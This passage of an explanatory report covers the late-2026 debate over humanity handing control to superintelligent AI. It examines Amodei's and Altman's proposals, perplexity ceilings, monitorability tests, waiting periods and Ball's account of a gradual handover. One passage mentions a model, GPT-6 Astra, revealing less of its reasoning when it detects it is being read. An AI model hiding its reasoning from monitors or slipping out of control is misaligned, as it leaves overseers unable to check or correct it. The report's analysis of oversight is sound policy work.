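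Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, joined the debate on 22 November, after Anthropic's mathematician released the Riemann proof. The progressive news site Common Dreams quotes him as writing in a post that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people should not be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He warned that people might lose control of a system 1,000 times more capable than themselves, and asked the industry to question its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

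Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should step in. The criticism is fair, because Wang called for leaving the "default path" without describing another one. Fithian suggested stopping the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiating an international deal with China. Senator Bernie Sanders, who responded to the post the same day, had introduced a bill with Representative Greg Casar in September. It would pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist, create a Cabinet-level agency for AI, and ban superintelligence, which would remove the need to decide about a handover if such a ban held everywhere.

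### The Axios report and Amodei's denial

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that rival executives were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic. People familiar with internal discussions said some employees agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. These sources are unnamed, no named employee defends the view in the article, and readers cannot tell how many people hold it. Mills also cites a slide from several years earlier, made public in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide may be a joke or one person's draft, so it is weak evidence of what the company wants in 2026.

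Amodei's own public remarks are better evidence. In February he told the New York Times that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn things over to AI. That month he also told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first, although in June he proposed banning such weapons inside the United States. AFP's report in The Standard quotes his 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders, and they'll be ordering humans". Mills explains that Amodei was talking about research laboratories, where an AI might take the place of the professor who directs graduate students, though the quote alone sounds like a forecast about society.

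One passage in Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" comes closer to government, because it concerns who gets what, which is a political question in every country. Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using criteria derived from human values. Altman seems to have been criticizing this passage in his early November post, since he objected to people being left with whatever tasks an AI considers worthy of reward. But Amodei presented the idea as one possibility, and he has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

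Amodei answered Axios within hours. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished governing people from performing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* adds that he compared the case for rule by AI to old arguments for autocracy. He argued that even if central rule were faster, its speed would not justify giving up self-determination.

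He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". In the post that Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) quotes, he wrote that they repeat slogans about human control without building their products any differently. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans.

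Most of Amodei's earlier remarks fit his distinction between tasks and government, but the distinction is hard to apply. Suppose a city lets an AI system draft its decisions on housing applications, and an official has to approve 300 of them in an eight-hour day. She has 96 seconds for each, so she signs nearly all of them. The system then decides in practice who gets a home, although formally it only performs a task and the official governs. Amodei thinks governments, companies, society and individuals should share the decisions about how much autonomy to allow, depending on the use, but he has not said where the limit lies.

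### The argument from self-driving cars

According to Mills, people who favour handing over decisions often start with self-driving cars. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people in a country drive 1,000 billion kilometres a year and cause 10 deaths per billion kilometres, while self-driving cars would cause 4. Handing over all the driving would save 6,000 lives a year. Anyone who wants people to keep driving has to explain why that is worth 6,000 deaths a year. Supporters extend the argument to curing diseases and preventing disasters. They think that once AI demonstrably does these things better than any person, refusing to hand over control is irrational and perhaps unethical.

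The argument works well for driving because cars produce a great deal of evidence. If a fleet were only as safe as human drivers, it would have about a 5% chance of covering 300 million kilometres without a death, so a clean record of that length would be good evidence that the fleet was safer. Governments make far fewer decisions that could ruin a country. If each such decision carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin, a system would still have about a 90% chance of making 100 of them without causing ruin, so a clean record would provide almost no information about the danger.

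People agree that a car crash is bad, but they disagree about how much inequality to accept for faster growth, and more data will not settle that disagreement. A self-driving car also leaves the destination to the passenger, so in Bostrom's terms it resembles a genie, which carries out one command. A system that distributes a country's resources is much closer to a sovereign. Still, some public decisions are frequent and easy to score, such as how to time traffic lights or when to open a floodgate. For these, the argument from safety records is strong, and a general slogan about human control is a poor answer to it.

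A commenter on *AI #161 Part 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and finds it hard to believe that people should still make the consequential decisions about economic policy and legal frameworks if a radical superintelligence exists. He can imagine a good future in which a single superintelligence enforces hard boundaries, especially against building other superintelligences, and leaves people a lot of freedom within them. This would be a milder version of Musk's uber-nanny. People would have real choices, but they could not change the boundaries if they came to think them wrong.

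### Legitimacy, agency and the way back

People who voted against a law accept being bound by it partly because they can try again at the next election. A government that reliably produced better results would not give them that chance. This is the point of Amodei's remark that people should never sacrifice legitimacy "at the altar of efficiency or security". Democracies delegate important decisions to unelected judges and central bankers, whose powers legislatures can change. Delegating to an AI system could also be legitimate if people could really take the authority back.

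Musk's comparison concerns agency, the ability to shape one's own life. He has predicted for more than a decade that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". At the DealBook Summit, Altman said, "I don't want to be a Labrador." Musk's only response to Amodei's denial was "interesting". A Labrador may have good food, medical care and a loving owner, but the owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds, and the dog can't object to moving to a city it hates. The comparison is a good argument that kind treatment isn't all that matters, but it doesn't show that a handover is likely. Musk has also backed technology that connects brains to computers so that people can keep up.

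Altman has also said that curing cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to lose all control over the future in return. Nobody has shown that a cure would require this. Amodei would let AI design cancer drugs, and a hospital can use such a drug without AI governing the country. On this example, the two men disagree less than their language suggests.

The headline of TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes Altman on losing control of the future. Even an obedient system would be hard to remove after 20 years of running a tax office, because the officials who knew how to do the work would have retired. Whether people can reverse a handover can determine whether it is worth making, even if the AI's judgement is equally good in both cases. Suppose a handover has a 95% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 units a year for 50 years, and a 5% chance of causing a loss of 300 units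 a year. If people can reverse a bad handover after one year, the average result is a gain of 460 units (475 − 15). If they can never reverse it, the average result is a loss of 275 units (475 − 750).

### Ball's silent consensus

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks people may give up control without ever voting on it. His essay *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture at Harvard, notes that the views are his own and not OpenAI's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate money and manufacture goods better than competitors whose employees use AI to help them. If people only slow the company down, its owners have a powerful reason to let the AI systems run it. If this happens across the economy, markets may come to serve the demands of machines at least as much as those of people.

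Each company can act sensibly and still contribute to a bad result. Suppose a company pays $5 to have a person check each contract its AI negotiates. On average, each check prevents errors that would cost the company $3 and outsiders another $4. The check is worth $7 in total, but the company saves $2 by dropping it. A competitor that keeps the checks has higher costs and may lose customers.

Ball's title refers to the belief that human primacy will end, which he says people in the industry usually whisper or leave unsaid. He told Axios that the belief was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles and added, "People don't always think it's good. Some people do." That qualification also matters for judging Mills' report, because an employee who expects a handover may dread it, and unnamed sources describing a consensus can easily blur the difference between expecting a handover and wanting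 one.

The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of the lecture, says that Ball defends "human chauvinism", the view that people should keep control of civilisation because they built it. On this view, AI systems might join the conversation, but it should remain a human one. Having built civilisation seems a weak basis for keeping control of it, since founders of companies do not keep the right to run them forever. A better reason is that people have to live with the results. The article also says that Ball would restrict some information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. If so, his remedy would worsen the concentration of power he warned about in his earlier essay.

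### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes two principles for shared industry standards. One would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The other would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders control of the future.

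They argue that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. A perfectly aligned system would presumably stop when people told it to, but people can only give useful orders if they understand the options. If a system offers two economic plans that no human can follow, and a minister picks the one it recommends, the system has made the decision without disobeying anyone. Bostrom's genie had the same difficulty when it tried to describe a large action in advance.

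Not understanding a surgeon's work doesn't leave a patient without control, because the patient can ask another surgeon and look up how earlier operations went. Mathematicians could likewise check the Riemann proof against an exact statement of the hypothesis. The essay's argument therefore applies best to decisions that can't be checked in such ways, which include most political ones.

The new proposal also differs from OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested limiting how much frontier AI could improve each year and having an international agency inspect the largest projects and track their computing power and energy. The new proposal calls for a ceiling instead of a yearly limit on improvement, and it leaves enforcement open.

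### Measuring the limit

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which Altman and Brockman call "our closest approximation of model IQ", used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. The product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). Lower is better and 1 is perfect, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

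Models predict pieces of text called tokens, and companies divide text into tokens differently. If a second model gave the same passage the same total probability of 1/64 but split it into six tokens, its perplexity would be 2, so it would look twice as good despite predicting the passage equally well. Regulators could correct for this by measuring per letter and choosing the test passages themselves. They could not currently check the figures OpenAI has published, because these come from the company's internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article relaying TechCrunch's reporting.

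InfoCom adds that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is worse, because a company could keep a model's perplexity at the permitted level and make it far more capable by letting it reason for longer. The company could also run more copies of the model, since a limit on perplexity does not limit the number of copies. No perplexity score corresponds to a person's intelligence, so the phrase "relative to people" depends entirely on the other tests, which the essay does not name.

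The first threshold may be easier to check. Altman and Brockman want the criteria for passing it to focus on monitorability, or how well people can observe what a model is doing. Pachocki had called for shared measures of this on 22 November, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Testers could plant forbidden behaviour in 200 of 10,000 runs and count how often a monitor catches it. If the monitor caught 190 of the 200, its detection rate would be 95%. But that rate would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of. GPT-6 Astra has also already shown that a model may reveal less of its reasoning when it detects that someone is reading.

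Altman admitted that the details would matter a lot. In the post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he says he expects monitoring and alignment to be the first limits on progress, and that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

### Amodei's waiting period and Anthropic's delay

A few hours before Altman and Brockman, Amodei had published the second part of his pacing essay, with five principles for a federal law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in full. Frontier developers would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release if the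 risk was unacceptable. Covering internal use is important because the Hugging Face attack began inside a company's own tests. All frontier developers would admit embedded evaluators. Smaller companies would be exempt.

Another principle is a speed limit. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Suppose self-improvement made each generation take half as long as the one before, starting at 120 days. Ten generations would then take about 240 days. If a 60-day wait were added in full to each generation, they would take about 840 days, and with a 90-day wait about 1,140. The wait sets a minimum length for each cycle, which by Ord's argument prevents progress from accelerating without limit in a finite time. In practice it would slow progress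 less than these figures suggest, because developers could keep working with the previous model. They might also release many small improvements, none large enough to trigger the rule.

The last principle would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. An agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei doesn't suggest any figures. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with it. He also supports three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that OpenAI also backs the bills, and that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections have improved the prospects for safety laws.

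Anthropic has taken some of these steps itself. It delayed pretraining (the long first stage of building a model) for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It is trying a 14-day waiting period, far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants from everyone. In the example above, 14 days would stretch ten generations from 240 days to 380. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety-related work and that more than 100 others will follow.

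Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A commitment this specific was missing in September. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. At that speed, a year's worth of the company's former progress takes about 26 weeks, so a six-week delay offsets less than a quarter of the time saved. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research has continued, which will recover some of the loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news also affects one day's price,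 but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss.

### How the proposals compare

| | Altman and Brockman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| What they would limit | How far AI may exceed people | How soon a new model may help build the next, and progress without matching safeguards |
| Measure | Perplexity and other tests | Days of waiting, and capability thresholds set by an agency |
| Enforcement | Left open | Federal law, with power to block training, use and release |
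| Figures | None | 60 to 90 days, but no threshold values |
| Company's own step | Published its perplexity record | Delayed pretraining and began a 14-day trial |

Both proposals would make developers prove that their safeguards had kept up before they went further. They differ most if alignment research succeeds. Under Amodei's thresholds, a developer with good enough safeguards could continue indefinitely, subject to waiting periods. Altman and Brockman's limit could still stop that developer, because even a perfectly safe system might be too far beyond people's understanding. Their proposal is more radical, but Amodei's is much closer to something a legislature could pass and a court could enforce.

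Early critics concentrated on Amodei because his plan gave them more to examine. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam complained that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan roundup. Amodei does ask for clear procedures, but a government could use the power to halt training to punish a company, so the law would need a quick route to an independent court. thezvi worried instead that the rules would be too weak. He supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that anyone could write requirements that a determined company could not game. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined it.

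Neither proposal does much about the handover Ball describes. A waiting period delays the next model, but an owner can dismiss his managers as soon as the current model is good enough to replace them. A ceiling on intelligence would not stop him either, because he would still have reason to replace his staff with a system only slightly better and cheaper than they are. To prevent the handover, a law would have to name the decisions that a person must make, such as sending troops into battle or taking a child from its parents. It would also have to give that person enough time and knowledge to refuse, which the official with 300 housing applications does not have.
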